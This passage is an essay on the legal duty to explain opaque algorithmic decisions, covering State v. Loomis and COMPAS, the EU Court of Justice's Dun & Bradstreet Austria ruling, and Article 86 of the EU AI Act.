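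Defenders of algorithms can also point out that people are opaque. In 1977, Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reported on shoppers who chose among four identical pairs of stockings laid out in a row. Forty percent chose the pair on the far right, and 12% chose the pair on the far left. When asked for their reasons, none of them mentioned position, and nearly all denied that it could have mattered. A judge's stated reasons may be no more accurate. John Zerilli and colleagues argued in 2019 that it is a double standard to demand a level of transparency from machines that nobody expects of human officials.

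This is not decisive, because people want reasons for more than learning what went on in the judge's head. A judge who writes that a defendant deserves a longer sentence because of an earlier burglary has also made a commitment. The defendant can show that there was no burglary, a higher court can hold that it was irrelevant, and the next defendant with a burglary can expect similar treatment. This is true even if the judge's real motive was a bad mood. An official who invents reasons for an AI's score makes no such commitment, because the reasons affect neither that score nor the next one.

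The double standard does count against requiring institutions to trace every step of a calculation, since no court has required that of a human being. Institutions can still be required to give grounds that decide the case and that the person can dispute.

### Loomis and the secret score

American law has required little explanation. In 2013, Eric Loomis pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to trying to flee a traffic officer and to driving a car without its owner's consent. Before sentencing, the court received a COMPAS risk assessment that rated him a high risk for reoffending. The judge mentioned the rating and sentenced him to six years in prison and five years of supervision. The maker of COMPAS treated how it weighed its inputs as a trade secret. Loomis argued that he could not challenge the score's accuracy without knowing how it worked, and that using a score based on group data violated his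 right to an individual sentence.

In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected Loomis's appeal. He could see the questions and answers behind his risk score and correct any wrong answers. Courts may use such scores, but not to determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long, and the judge must give other grounds that independently support the sentence. The court also required every report containing such a score to warn judges, among other things, that the calculation was secret, that nobody had yet validated the tool for Wisconsin's population, and that some studies suggested it rated minority offenders as a higher risk than it should. In 2017 the United States Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

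COMPAS was opaque because its calculation was kept secret. According to Doboszewski and Elder, its documentation suggests that the calculation is not too complex to understand, so the company could have ended the dispute by publishing it. The secrecy also hampered the tool's critics. When journalists at ProPublica argued that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants, they relied on their own model, which imitated its scores, and Rudin objected that this model could not show how COMPAS itself reached those scores.

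A truthful account of a wholly opaque network could satisfy *Loomis* rather easily. The network's owner would list the inputs and state that nobody can explain how they lead to the score, and that statement would become one more warning. The protection comes from the judge's own reasons, and its strength depends on whether the judge can assess the person without the score.

Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, put great faith in this kind of human judgment. In one of their examples, a system flags somebody as a threat, and a guard can correct it because the video shows that the person is unarmed. A judge can't tell by looking at Loomis whether he will reoffend, and may well rely on the score while writing down other reasons.

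### What European law asks for

The European Union's data protection law goes further, entitling people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" when a computer alone makes an important decision about them. In February 2025, the EU Court of Justice interpreted this phrase in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (case C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet indicated that the customer could not afford it.

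The Court held that the agency must explain, concisely and intelligibly, the "procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data. Neither a complicated formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. The Court in effect recognised that a calculation can be fully disclosed and still opaque. Most patients would learn nothing even from the arithmetic of the small tumour network.

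A company that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret must still give the information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person may see. The Court also ruled out national laws that deny access as a general rule whenever a trade secret is at stake.

An agency can partly explain an opaque network in this way and still tell the truth. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell people how far different data about them would have changed the result. The agency can find this out by running the calculation again with other values, even if nobody understands how it works. It can then truthfully tell a customer, "With €200 more income a month, you would have passed," and the customer can use that information.

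However, such a statement is true of one customer and may be false of the next, like the effect of age in the small tumour network. There may also be dozens of changes that would have reversed the decision, and the agency chooses which to mention. Most importantly, a list of changes doesn't state the principles on which the system works. If the Court's phrase means that somebody must be able to state those principles, an agency with a large network would have to admit that it doesn't know them, and it could comply only by using a system that it can describe. The judgment allows both readings, and national courts will have to choose between them.

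Article 86 of the EU's AI Act creates a related right for decisions in which a person uses the output of a high-risk AI system, for instance in hiring, credit or public benefits. Anyone whom such a decision significantly harms can ask the organisation that used the system for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of the "main elements of the decision taken", unless other EU law already grants the same right. The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the starting date. The National Law Review reported in July 2026, in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, that an amending law had moved the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and, for some, to August 2028. Article 86 covers only high-risk systems of the kind listed in the Act's third annex, so people probably can't make much use of it before December 2027.

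An organisation can describe a system's role in a decision without understanding the system. An employer might truthfully and clearly say that a network ranked 400 applicants, that a manager read only the top 30, and that this applicant came 212th. The main elements of the decision can be harder to explain. If the manager had read the application and found that it lacked a required licence, the licence would be the main element, and the applicant could produce one. But nobody read this application, so the main element was the rank. If the employer can't say what the rank was based on, the applicant has learned who made the decision but has not been given a reason they could dispute.
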